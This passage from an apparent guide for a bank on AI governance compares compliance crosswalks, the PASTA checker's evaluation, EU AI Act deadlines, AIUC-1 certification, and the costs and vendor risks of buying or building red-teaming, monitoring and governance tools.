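Suppose monitoring of the bank's credit-scoring model showed that the share of self-employed applicants had doubled, staff found that the model was wrongly rejecting many of them, and engineers retrained it. Staff would attach the file on this episode to a control called "investigate and correct failures in use". The middle column below follows a table by Ozkaya (2026), a consultant who matched the three frameworks by topic.

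| Framework | Related passage | What the file leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Manage: prioritise, treat and escalate risks | Whether other systems get the same treatment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Clauses 9 and 10: performance evaluation and improvement | Whether managers review the controls as a whole |
| EU AI Act | Post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting | Whether a monitoring plan exists, and whether any serious incident reached the authority |

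The file is useful evidence for all three, but it is not enough on its own for any of them. Ozkaya calls the table a conceptual alignment for planning and warns that it is not a formal mapping of controls or legal advice.

Mappings also differ in what they treat as equivalent. NIST links its item Govern 1.5, on ongoing monitoring and periodic review, to ISO clauses 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4, on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. Ozkaya puts monitoring under clauses 9 and 10. Both can be right, because Govern 1.5 is about reviewing the risk management process, while Ozkaya's row is about monitoring systems in use. Software that matched passages on the word "monitoring" would miss this difference.

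Mappings can also be out of date. NIST based its ISO mapping on the final draft of the standard. The EU entry in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* dates from January 2023, about eighteen months before the AI Act entered into force, and covers the Act as proposed. A buyer should ask which edition of each text the vendor used.

The vendor TheArtOfService has published two very different counts of how many EU AI Act requirements ISO/IEC 42001 covers. *AI governance* divides the Act into 43 requirements and finds that an organisation that meets ISO/IEC 42001 already has evidence for 17 of them, or 40%. The figure for the NIST framework is 11, after reviewers rejected 9 of 41 candidate mappings. But *EU AI Act vs ISO/IEC 42001:2023* advertises 98% coverage by ISO/IEC 42001, with 42 of the 43 requirements mapped. The same page gives the number of gaps as zero at the top and 22 further down.

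The higher figure seems to count every requirement that has some counterpart in the ISO standard, and the lower one only those that ISO evidence would help to meet. Neither figure comes from a regulator. The lower one is more believable, since a standard for running an organisation can't specify much about how a particular credit model must perform. A bank that buys a platform because of a "98% coverage" claim could find that more than half of the work remains.

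### Questionnaires and automated collection

Yang and colleagues found two main designs among products that assess compliance. LumeNova, VerifyWise, Collibra and Credo AI use questionnaires. After registering a system, the user answers questions about one law or standard, with later questions depending on earlier answers. The product then lists gaps and recommendations. OneTrust, OpenLayer and Vanta instead collect evidence from code, system settings and the automated pipeline that builds and releases software.

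| | Questionnaire | Automated collection |
|---|---|---|
| Works from | The first proposal | The point at which code or a running system exists |
| Can establish | The purpose, the reasons for a decision, who takes responsibility | Which version ran, which tests it passed, which settings were on |
| Can't establish | That the answers are true or that a safeguard works | That the tests were suitable or that anybody considered the results |

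Suppose the bank requires a person to review every refusal of credit, and the model's owner answers on the questionnaire that this happens. The case system's log shows that reviewers opened 380 of last month's 400 refusals, for a median of six seconds each. The log gives an auditor good reason to doubt the reviews, which the questionnaire could not. But the auditor couldn't tell from the log alone that the bank had such a rule, or who had to enforce it.

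The bank therefore needs both designs, with people answering only what software can't record. This also limits repetition, because questionnaire products require a separate form for each regulation, according to Yang and colleagues. A bank that uses one to follow three frameworks will describe its human oversight three times, perhaps in slightly different ways.

A newer idea is to use one file as both the record and the rule. Yang and colleagues describe Policy Cards, machine-readable files that set out what an agent may, must and must not do, and that engineers can build into the release pipeline. The bank's rule about balances could go in such a file. The document would then be more likely to stay consistent with the software, although somebody would still have to test that the software follows the rule.

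### PASTA, a compliance checker with published results

Vendors usually keep the workings of their products confidential, so the best measured example is PASTA, the research tool that Yang and colleagues built. It replaces the separate questionnaires with one model card and works like this:

1. A developer fills in the 23 sections of the card in ordinary language.
2. The software pairs each section with each article of the chosen laws and drops the pairs that have nothing to do with each other, such as contact details and risk management.
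3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores each remaining pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation) and gives its reason.
4. The software turns the scores into a colour-coded chart, summaries and a table of problems with suggested fixes.

The second step left 2,204 of 4,907 pairs, a reduction of 55%. The paper reports a reduction of 44.9%, but that is the share of pairs that remained.

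The study's users took an average of 28.4 minutes to fill in the card. Checking it against five policies took less than two minutes and cost about $3. At $50 an hour, the rate paid to the study's lawyers, a developer's time to fill in the card would cost about $24, around eight times as much as the check. Preparing the whole EU AI Act for the tool took just over two minutes and cost $4.44, not counting an optional human review of 15 to 20 minutes.

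To test PASTA's accuracy, the study had three lawyers score 324 pairs, each made up of a card section and an article from the EU AI Act or California's consumer privacy law. The rank correlation between PASTA's scores and the lawyers' was 0.63 for the severity of violations and 0.76 for whether a section was relevant to an article. A correlation of 1 means both put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The lawyers agreed only moderately among themselves (0.59 for severity, on a scale where 1 is full agreement), so no tool could have matched all three.

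These are good results for a $3 check, but several features of the test flatter the tool:

- PASTA came within one point of the lawyers' median severity score in 94% of cases. Its errors were smallest on low-severity pairs, which dominated the sample, and a tool that always answered "no violation" might have done well on those too.
- It tended to score severe violations too low. Yang and colleagues describe this as conservative, but for a compliance officer an understated breach is usually the more expensive mistake.
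- The lawyers saw only the sections in which PASTA had found the most problems. The test therefore says little about problems in sections that PASTA considered clean.
- All 324 pairs came from three systems. The published margin of error, 0.56 to 0.69 for the severity correlation, treats the pairs as independent and so is too narrow.

Twelve people then used PASTA on their own systems. They rated its usability somewhat above average and took about six and a half minutes to go through a report. They were more confident about finding problems (4.73 out of 5) than about finding ways to fix them (3.91). Ten brought systems from research projects and only one from a job in industry, so it is hard to say how well PASTA would work for a bank's staff.

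None of this establishes that a system complies with the law. PASTA assesses a written description, not the system itself, so if the bank's card states that a person reviews every refusal, PASTA will treat that safeguard as real. The lawyers judged pairs of text, and neither they nor a regulator judged a whole system. The researchers also did not follow up on whether the users fixed anything. Yang and colleagues write that they tested agreement with experts, not legal sufficiency.

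The laws also change. The timed runs date from December 2025, seven months before the EU amended the AI Act. One of the five policies, Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was a bill that lapsed in parliament. Such a tool can show a bank's lawyers where to look first, provided somebody keeps its legal texts up to date.

### What the law requires, and when

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The dates below come from the amending regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

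| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions and the duty on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
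| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The duties for listed uses were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Crosswalks and vendor guides from before July 2026 probably have the wrong dates, though Ozkaya's, from June, includes a warning that the dates might change.

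The bank's credit model falls under the high-risk duties if it scores individuals. The website assistant probably doesn't, even though the bank put it in its own highest tier, because the law doesn't list answering questions about fees or blocking lost cards as high-risk uses. The transparency rules still require that customers be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system.

The postponement gives the bank more time, but it also makes a history of the model's versions more valuable. A high-risk system in use before the new date stays outside these duties until its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) If the credit model goes live in 2026 and engineers retrain it every year, the bank may have to show when the first version went into use and what each later change did. A registry that overwrites old entries would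 destroy that evidence.

The amendment changed several other duties that affect records:

- Deployers of high-risk systems may, exceptionally, use sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to look for bias. They must record why this was strictly necessary and why other data would not do, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A platform that archives every test file indefinitely would break this rule.
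- Organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A record of the training offered is better evidence here than a pass mark.
- The Commission no longer has to impose a standard template for the post-market monitoring plan. It must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, and until then any template in a product is the vendor's own interpretation.
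- Smaller companies get simpler documentation duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that these now extend to small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business.

The new US state laws on frontier AI apply to the developers of the most capable models, so they concern the bank's supplier more than the bank. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had also voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The bank can ask its supplier for the resulting documents,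 but they will contain little about wrong answers on overdraft fees.

### Certification and AIUC-1

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, but it does not certify any particular model. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that is meant to fill this gap through tests of the agent itself.

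According to Schellman, an audit firm that takes part in the scheme, AIUC first helps the applicant close gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then tests the agent in use with hostile scenarios for failures such as leaked data, unsafe tool calls and invented answers. Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman says there are thousands of scenarios and that testing continues every quarter. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the applicant's policies and operational controls under the same scheme.

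Quarterly tests of behaviour are better evidence about an agent than a yearly review of documents, but AIUC has a conflict of interest. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit and advisory firms and announced its own certificate in May, describes AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance. The same company helps applicants prepare, tests them, issues the certificate and has insurance to sell. Insurance gives it some reason to be strict, because an insurer pays when a bad agent causes a loss, but certification fees give it a reason to be lenient. Schellman assesses applicants but does not advise them, which makes the audit more independent but not the technical tests. arc42's *AIUC-1* also cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative of a single small company.

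Governance platforms have begun to include the AIUC-1 standard. Credo AI added it in September 2026 and promotes its platform and the standard together as a stronger path to an independent audit. Having the controls in the platform may save a customer some preparation, but the customer still has to pass the tests.

A buyer who receives an AIUC-1 certificate from a supplier should ask which agent and version it covers, which tools the agent had during the tests, and how often it failed. If a bank buys a certified agent and then gives it permission to block cards, the earlier tests can't show how it will use that permission.

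### Complete records for an untested system

The bank can have a full set of records for a system that nobody has tested properly. Suppose a control requires a bias test of the credit model, and the owner attaches last year's report, which covers the version before retraining. The platform detects an attachment and marks the control complete. Because the control is mapped to the AI Act, the NIST framework and the ISO standard, the outdated report counts as evidence for all three, and the dashboard shows green for each.

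The best overview of how companies produce this documentation is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews interviews, surveys and other studies of people who build AI. Studies up to 2022 often found no such documentation. More recent ones describe designated staff, structured records and performance targets for documentation, but they also report unclear responsibility for the documents, standards that differ between teams, and models that change faster than anyone can update the documents.

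Some practitioners told researchers that they feared their work was turning into a "check-the-box" exercise, mainly because they had too little time and too few staff. Deng and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing the underlying practice. They compare this to employment law, where courts came to accept anti-discrimination procedures as evidence of diligence even if nothing else had changed. A record of such procedures can therefore have legal value, which gives companies a reason to produce it. Most of the studies cover predictive or other traditional machine learning, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether findings about documentation carry over to generative AI. The studies also rely mainly on what people said about their own workplaces, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

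Asking for more paperwork doesn't solve the problem. In a study that Deng and colleagues cite, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the results to defend their model. An assessment tool can even make records worse. One PASTA user said they might delete a passage from the card if the tool flagged it as a problem.

A few settings make this harder. The platform can reject test reports that have no version number, reopen the control whenever the version changes, and keep old copies of the model card so that deletions are visible. An auditor can then pick one completed control, trace it back to the raw test output, check that the version matches the live system, and watch the engineers rerun 20 of the cases. That takes an afternoon and reveals more than reading 200 completed forms. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators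 ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified. The bank can apply the same rule to itself by requiring each recorded risk to be linked to a change in the system or to the name of the person who accepted it.

There is still a good case for making people write documentation. PASTA's users found the model card mentally demanding, yet one said it felt "like a check-up on my system rather than random paperwork", and another went back through the code to see what was missing. After reading their reports, six of the twelve users named obligations they had not considered before, such as registering a dataset. Five of the seven who had thought they were familiar with AI policy had overlooked major obligations. Deng and colleagues also cite practitioners who said a written design guide from Google revealed risks to customers that they had missed.

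This evidence is thin because the twelve participants were volunteers with no launch date to meet, and the study had no comparison group. But a plausible explanation is that developers must think about how somebody might misuse a system before they can describe it. The benefit depends on who does the writing, and vendors are starting to automate that too. Credo AI, for instance, offers a tool for registering systems and mapping their risks to controls. The bank can safely let software fill in version numbers, settings and test results. The people who build the assistant should write the sections on purpose, misuse and human oversight, early enough to change the design.

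## Buying a platform or building the same functions in-house

The bank can buy one platform that performs the functions described so far, have its own engineers build them, or assemble them from free open-source tools. Much of the published advice comes from companies that sell platforms. They make some good arguments, but their cost comparisons need checking.

### The vendors' case

A platform comes with attack libraries, standard tests and controls that the vendor has already mapped to laws. Keeping that mapping up to date is tedious. When the EU moved its AI Act dates in July 2026, every company with its own mapping had to correct it, whereas a vendor could do so once for all its customers. *The Build vs. Buy Math* (Sanders, 2026), an article for Credo AI, calls a custom governance tool "a permanent software commitment" for this reason. That is a fair description, though a buyer still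 has to check the vendor's mapping, as TheArtOfService's two very different counts showed.

A platform can also keep one record across suppliers. If the bank uses models from three companies, each company's dashboard may cover only its own model. Gartner argues for specialist platforms largely because they provide central oversight, including of outside suppliers' systems and AI features inside other software. Arize's *Build vs. buy AI observability tooling* adds that when companies build their own monitoring, practices stay inconsistent between teams and some investigations take days.

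Buying a platform can also make testing more independent of the team under review, but that depends mostly on who runs the product. A vendor's staff have no launch date to meet at the bank, so they have less reason to write easy tests. If the assistant's engineers choose the cases, set the threshold and can edit the grader's instructions, buying the software adds little independence. A separate team inside the bank using free tools would be more independent.

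Vendors also argue that buying a platform frees the customer's engineers for other work. Splunk's *The Eval Engineering Lifecycle and How to Implement It* argues that engineers should be building their company's product rather than "evaluation plumbing". Splunk admits that the plumbing is simple enough to build, since a model grader is a series of calls to a language model and experts can record their verdicts in a spreadsheet.

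Three vendors have estimated the cost of building these functions in-house. Openlayer sells governance software, LangWatch sells software for running applications based on language models, and Future AGI sells evaluation and monitoring.

| Vendor | Estimated cost of building | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Openlayer | $800,000 to $1.2 million a year | 12 to 18 months until the records are ready for an audit |
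| LangWatch | $1.5 million to $2.5 million a year | 6 to 12 months to a first version |
| Future AGI | $430,000 to $980,000 in the first year | 6 to 12 months |

The highest figure is almost six times the lowest, partly because the three vendors have different products in mind. LangWatch assumes that building in-house would take six to ten engineers, which works out at $250,000 each. It estimates that its own product would cost $100,000 to $500,000 a year with "zero new headcount". Much of the gap between its two estimates comes from this difference in staffing, but a bank that bought the product would still need somebody to connect the assistant, write the rule about balances and respond to alerts.

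Openlayer also warned buyers about the AI Act's August 2026 deadline. For listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring, that deadline is now December 2027. By Openlayer's estimate, a bank that started building in December 2026 would finish between December 2027 and June 2028. The deadline is therefore a weaker reason to buy than it was, though it still matters somewhat for the credit model. It matters very little for the website assistant, which probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

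### The case for building

The bank's engineers know which product documents are out of date, which fees confuse customers and which system records a blocked card. A vendor can't put that knowledge into a ready-made test.

In-house teams also have access to the call-centre records and real conversations that make the best test material. Sending this data to a vendor adds another company that could leak it. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) quotes an executive who said, "I can't risk client data mixing with someone else's model". Worries about data don't by themselves require building from scratch, because some vendors offer versions that customers can run on their own servers. Arize recommends this option to companies that want control without writing the product themselves.

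Fit with existing systems matters just as much in daily work. The bank already has a pipeline that tests every software change and a rota of people who answer alerts. If engineers add 300 questions about fees to that pipeline, a bad result stops the release, as any other fault would. A bought platform needs connectors to do this, and staff have one more dashboard to check.

Many of the tools are free. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source ones. Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT all had new releases between September and November 2026. Others were less active. DeepTeam's latest release was a year old, and promptmap's code had not changed since December 2025. Free tools can also create security work. Tencent's A.I.G has no login, so its developers warn users not to put its web interface on the public internet.

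The newest argument for building is that AI has made programming much cheaper. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) describes coding agents that plan a program, write it, run tests and fix the faults. With these agents, a small team can deliver in days or weeks what once took a large team months. Investors took the threat to software vendors seriously, and an index of software shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026.

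Klotz thinks the threat is overstated. By a common rule of thumb, running, maintaining and improving a program accounts for 60–80% of its lifetime cost, and writing it accounts for the other 20–40%. If AI halves the cost of writing, the total falls by only 10–20%. Even if writing the program were free, the total would fall by no more than 40%. But the rule of thumb is based on work from 1980 to 2002, and AI agents are starting to do maintenance as well. If AI also halved the cost of running, maintaining and improving the program, the total would fall by half.

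Klotz examined seven factors, including cost, vendor lock-in, speed and compliance, and concluded that building makes most sense for simple utilities and for software that sets a company apart, while buying is still usually better for regulated and mission-critical systems. Klotz reasoned from economic theory and presented no data on how real projects turned out. Klotz also pointed out that a company that builds with coding agents owns its code but depends on the supplier of the agents to maintain it, which enthusiasts for building tend to forget. Vendors can use the same agents to improve their products.

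Several vendors concede part of the case for building in-house. Evans (2026), writing for OneTrust in *Buy Vs. Build*, calls home-grown tools for sorting and registering new AI projects "a very common trend". Fiddler AI accepts in *AI Observability* that an in-house monitoring tool can be cost-effective for a business with only a few models. Last9, another monitoring vendor, estimates in *Why you should (not) build your own observability stack* that a decent basic system made from open-source parts takes a few weeks. These statements run against the vendors' interests, so they deserve more trust than the estimates in the table.

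### Choosing function by function

Most companies can buy some functions and build others. TCS, a consultancy that advises banks on model risk, describes a range of options from a bespoke system, through separate components from several vendors, to a full platform licence. Fiddler AI says teams often base in-house monitoring on open-source tools. A sensible mixture for the bank might look like this.

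| Function | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and approvals | A home-grown form, or a module in compliance software the bank already owns | A few dozen entries need little more than a database and reminders |
| Links between controls and laws | Buy | The laws change, and a vendor spreads the work over many customers |
| Attack generation and test runs | Open-source tools | They are free and fit into the bank's release pipeline |
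| Test cases, thresholds and grader instructions | Write in-house | They depend on the bank's products and rules |
| Traces and alerts | Extend existing monitoring software, or run an open-source tool | Staff already know how to respond to its alerts |
| General content filters | Buy, or download a free model | Training one takes data and skills that most banks lack |
| Limits on what the assistant may do | Write in-house, inside the card system | The model can't skip them there |

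The main difficulty in combining bought and in-house components is connecting them. The organization has to maintain the shared identifier that links the registry, test results and traces, even if every other component comes from outside.

The right mix of buying and building also changes with scale. A form built in-house works well for 20 systems and one set of rules. With 300 systems in eight countries, maintaining the form takes as much work as running a small software business, and a platform starts to look cheap.

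### Published prices

Yang and colleagues collected prices for the ten products in their April 2026 paper. Vendors may have changed their prices since, and large customers usually negotiate. Where a price is monthly, the yearly figure is that price multiplied by 12.

| Product | Published price | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| VerifyWise | $799 a month for five uses of AI and two frameworks | About $9,600 |
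| OneTrust | $827 to $2,275 a month, depending on the policy | About $9,900 to $27,300 |
| Vanta | From $14,000 a year | From $14,000 |
| IBM watsonx.governance | $36,000 a year for five uses, 25 users and 12,000 evaluations | $36,000 |
| Atlan | From $100,000 a year | From $100,000 |
| Collibra | $170,000 a year | $170,000 |
| Amazon Bedrock (Guardrails) | $29,462 a month | About $354,000 |
| Credo AI, LumeNova, OpenLayer | Not public | Not public |

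Amazon's price isn't comparable to the others. It covers one unit of Claude Instant, an old language model, running continuously, so it is mostly the price of the model and a poor measure of what filtering costs.

The limits on a package can matter more than its headline price. A bank with 60 registered uses would need twelve of IBM's packages, which would come to $432,000 a year without a discount. The evaluation allowance may also run out quickly. If each graded reply counts as one evaluation, the bank's weekly sample of 1,000 replies would use 12,000 in twelve weeks.

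Vendors of testing tools publish even less about their prices. In November 2026, Agent Security Index found prices for only one of six commercial red-teaming products, Enkrypt AI, which charges $149 or $1,499 a month for its standard paid plans. Promptfoo's free edition allows up to 10,000 test messages a month.

### A three-year comparison

Suppose an engineer costs the bank $250,000 a year, including overheads. The bank compares three options over three years:

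- **A bought platform** has a licence at $100,000 a year and takes half an engineer's time to run: 3 × ($100,000 + $125,000) = $675,000.
- **Building from scratch** takes two engineers in the first year and one in each year after that: $500,000 + $250,000 + $250,000 = $1 million.
- **Open-source tools** take half an engineer's time to set up and run: 3 × $125,000 = $375,000.

These figures are illustrative assumptions. Under them, building from scratch never becomes cheaper for the bank than buying the platform, because even after the first year it costs $250,000 annually, compared with $225,000 for the platform.

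The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Platform | From scratch | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $675,000 | $1,000,000 | $375,000 |
| Licence costs $36,000 a year | $483,000 | $1,000,000 | $375,000 |
| Licence costs $170,000 a year | $885,000 | $1,000,000 | $375,000 |
| Platform needs no engineer | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $375,000 |
| Open-source tools need a full-time engineer | $675,000 | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
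| AI halves the building team in the first year only | $675,000 | $750,000 | $375,000 |
| AI halves the building team in all three years | $675,000 | $500,000 | $375,000 |

The result depends mostly on how much of the engineers' time each option takes. Raising the licence fee from $36,000 to $170,000 doesn't change the cost ranking of the three options. The ranking reverses in four of the table's cases, and a change in staffing causes three of those reversals. The open-source option loses its cost advantage over the platform once it needs 0.9 of a full-time engineer instead of 0.5, which is two more days of work a week. AI coding makes building from scratch cheaper than buying only if it also reduces maintenance work.

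Before it commits, a bank could have one engineer set up the open-source tools for the website assistant and another set up a trial of the platform, then compare the hours each spent after a month. Set-up time is a poor guide to three years of upkeep, but it is better evidence than a vendor's estimate.

The $375,000 option also includes less than the $675,000 one. Open-source testing and tracing tools don't usually come with approval forms or links to the AI Act. Adding VerifyWise at its published price would bring the total to about $404,000. Future AGI estimates that servers cost $20,000 to $60,000 for a company that runs open-source monitoring itself. If that is a yearly figure, servers would raise the three-year total without VerifyWise to between $435,000 and $555,000. The estimates for all three options exclude the people who label replies, read flagged messages and answer compliance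 questions, because the bank needs them whichever software it uses.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. If building takes a year, the bank must either keep the assistant off its website or check it by hand in the meantime. Free tools and bought platforms both avoid most of this wait. Future AGI estimates that self-hosted open-source monitoring takes one to three weeks to set up.

### The claim that buying succeeds twice as often

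Vendors can cite *The GenAI Divide* as evidence for buying. It found that external partnerships reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools that companies built themselves. Challapally and colleagues wrote it for Project NANDA, an MIT-linked group that works on networks of AI agents. Some press accounts wrongly say that internal projects succeeded "one-third as often", which would mean about 22%. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) correctly gives the reported ratio as two to one.

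The figures are based on what people at 52 organisations said about their own projects in interviews during the first half of 2025. They cover generative AI in general, such as tools for summarising calls or reviewing contracts. Challapally and colleagues give no separate result for software that tests or governs AI, so the ratio is at best indirect evidence about the bank's choice.

It isn't clear what the percentages measure. The report's text presents them as success rates, but a table labels them "% of Deployments", and there they add up to 99%, which would make them shares of the successful projects. Turning shares into success rates requires knowing how many projects of each kind began. Challapally and colleagues say they lack precise totals, but they saw far more attempts to build than to buy. If 66 of 100 bought projects and 33 of 200 built ones succeeded, for example, the shares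 would match the table, but the success rates would be 66% and 17%. Buying would then look better than the published ratio suggests.

Another chart in the report conflicts with these rates. It shows that 20% of organisations piloted specialised tools and only 5% implemented them successfully, or one in four of those that ran a pilot. If every pilot were either a purchase with a 67% chance of success or a build with a 33% chance, the overall rate would be between 33% and 67%. The two results must therefore use different definitions of success or count different things. In the chart, success means a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, which is a stricter test than deployment.

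Selection could explain the whole gap. Companies tend to buy when a product for the job already exists, and to build when the job is unusual. Suppose easy projects succeed 80% of the time and hard ones 20%, whether bought or built. If 78% of the bought projects are easy but only 22% of the built ones are, then 67% of the bought projects and 33% of the built ones will succeed.

Differences in how projects start add to the problem. An internal experiment that an engineer drops within a week may count as a failed build, whereas a purchase has usually passed a budget request and a legal review before anyone calls it a project. The comparison is also uneven because the 67% applies to partnerships with customised tools that learn from use, while the 33% covers internally built tools without that condition.

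Challapally and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that companies that choose partnerships may differ in skill and appetite for risk, and that the correlation doesn't prove that buying causes success. In their conclusion, they nevertheless advise companies to buy rather than build, and they promote NANDA's own technology. BigDATAwire reports that critics question the project's neutrality because of its ties to companies developing agent protocols. The finding is a reason to ask why an internal project might stall, but the bank shouldn't use the 67% and 33% figures in its cost comparison.

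### When the vendor changes hands

A platform that suits the bank today may have a different owner next year. Gartner expects the market to consolidate, which it thinks could make young vendors financially safer but leave customers with products that no longer meet their needs. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight acquisitions of AI security start-ups in 18 months, for more than $2 billion in total. Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, and Check Point paid about $300 million for Lakera, which makes guardrails.

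Testing, monitoring and governance vendors are also being bought. In August 2026 Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software for ordinary IT systems, agreed to buy Arize for $915 million, according to Whiting (2026) in *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported the deal's completion in October. Veeam paid $1.73 billion for Securiti AI, a privacy and governance vendor, according to IAPP's *Recent privacy tech vendor acquisitions may signal renewed investor interest*. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, one of the four red-teaming tools that Zhou and colleagues compared.

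Many customers will gain from these deals. Forrester points out that AI checks will arrive in security products that companies already use, so they won't have to connect a separate product. It advises customers to ask which features are available now and whether the new owner will bundle them or charge extra.

Other customers lose the product altogether. Humanloop, which sold software for managing and evaluating AI applications, emailed its users on 17 July 2025 to say it was closing. It set 8 September, 53 days later, as the date for permanently deleting their accounts, logs and test results. The founders and several engineers joined Anthropic, but *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) notes that Anthropic did not technically acquire the company's assets or intellectual property. A contract that protects customers only if someone buys the vendor's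 assets might therefore not have helped Humanloop's customers.

Neptune, whose software recorded how companies trained their models, closed after OpenAI agreed to buy it. Neptune (2025) announced the closure on 3 December and gave customers of its hosted service three months to leave, with refunds for unused time. It supplied an export tool, but didn't add instructions for exporting the model registry until 11 February, about three weeks before the service closed. Companies that ran the software on their own servers also had to act, because Neptune planned to delete the installation files on 8 March. After the closure, Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* confirmed that all hosted data had been deleted and could not be recovered.

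A shutdown is more serious for a platform that stores compliance evidence than for most products, because it could destroy a bank's only record of who approved a credit model and what tests the model had passed. The bank also needs time to choose a replacement. Challapally and colleagues cite procurement records in which companies took between two and eighteen months from inviting bids to using the new system. Humanloop's customers had less than two months to switch.

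Vendors that advise customers to buy can also become part of another company. *Should You Build or Buy LLM Observability?* (Lam, 2025), an article for the monitoring vendor Helicone, lists "zero maintenance" as an advantage of buying. According to a notice now above the article, Helicone is part of Experiential Labs and details will follow.

### When a model supplier owns the test tool

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo, the red-teaming tool described earlier. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites a reported valuation of $86 million in July 2025. Promptfoo had 23 employees, but its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 130,000 developers used the tool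 each month and that its users included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's tests and reports into its own platform for running agents. A customer could then rent the model, run the agent, test it and document the results with one company's products. That would be convenient, and engineers would probably test more often. But the company supplying the model would also control the software that tests it and the format of the report.

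The conflict of interest could lead OpenAI to delay adding attacks that expose weaknesses in its own models, quickly add those that expose weaknesses in competitors' models, or give its own platform the best features. Customers who test a rival's model might also pass information about its weaknesses to OpenAI, because Promptfoo requests attacks from a cloud service. None of the sources reports that any of this has happened.

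Users also have safeguards. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep Promptfoo open source and to support a range of model suppliers, and The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports a similar pledge from OpenAI about the licence. In November 2026, eight months after the announcement, Agent Security Index still listed Promptfoo under the permissive MIT licence, with a release from late October. Outsiders can read the code and continue an old version if they dislike a new one. This protects them much less against changes to the cloud service, which they can't inspect in the same way.

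Perfect independence was already rare before the deal. In a commentary on the purchase, TinyFish praises Promptfoo as a tool that belonged to none of the companies it evaluated, but adds that one of them had invested in it. Microsoft owns PyRIT and NVIDIA owns garak, and both companies develop models. Inspect is a free evaluation tool from UK AISI, a government body that does not sell models.

The bank can check for favouritism by writing its own set of 300 cases, running them through two tools with different owners, and grading the results from system records wherever possible. Where it needs a model as a grader, it can choose one from a company that supplies neither of the models being compared. If Promptfoo ranks OpenAI's model first and the second tool ranks it last on the same cases, staff should read the replies before believing either result.

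Ownership can also affect which models a tool may use. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November. OpenAI used a change-of-control clause to cancel, and said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. A testing platform whose graders run on a rival's model could lose access in the same way, and the bank would have to calibrate a new grader at short notice. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that Cursor's users could still reach supported OpenAI models through their own accounts. A bank that pays for its graders through its own account has the same protection.

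### Terms to agree before signing

Switching becomes harder the longer a company uses a platform. The chief information officer of a large financial firm told Challapally and colleagues that once a company has taught a system its workflows, "the switching costs become prohibitive". In *When is building your LLM evals actually worth it?*, Future AGI warns that customers who leave a platform with no open software underneath can't take the definitions of their measures or the structure of their traces with them. Old scores are of little use if nobody can tell how the platform calculated them. Future AGI recommends a platform built on open software that the customer could keep running after leaving the vendor.

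The bank has the most bargaining power before it signs. It should ask for these terms:

- **Full export at any time, in a documented format.** This should cover test cases, grader instructions, human labels, approvals, traces and every past version of each registry entry. Humanloop exported its records in a common text format, but customers with more than a million logs had to arrange a special export.
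- **At least twelve months' notice of closure.** The term should apply whether another company buys the vendor, hires its staff or does neither.
- **A right to leave with a refund** if a supplier of the bank's models, or a competitor of the bank, gains control of the vendor.
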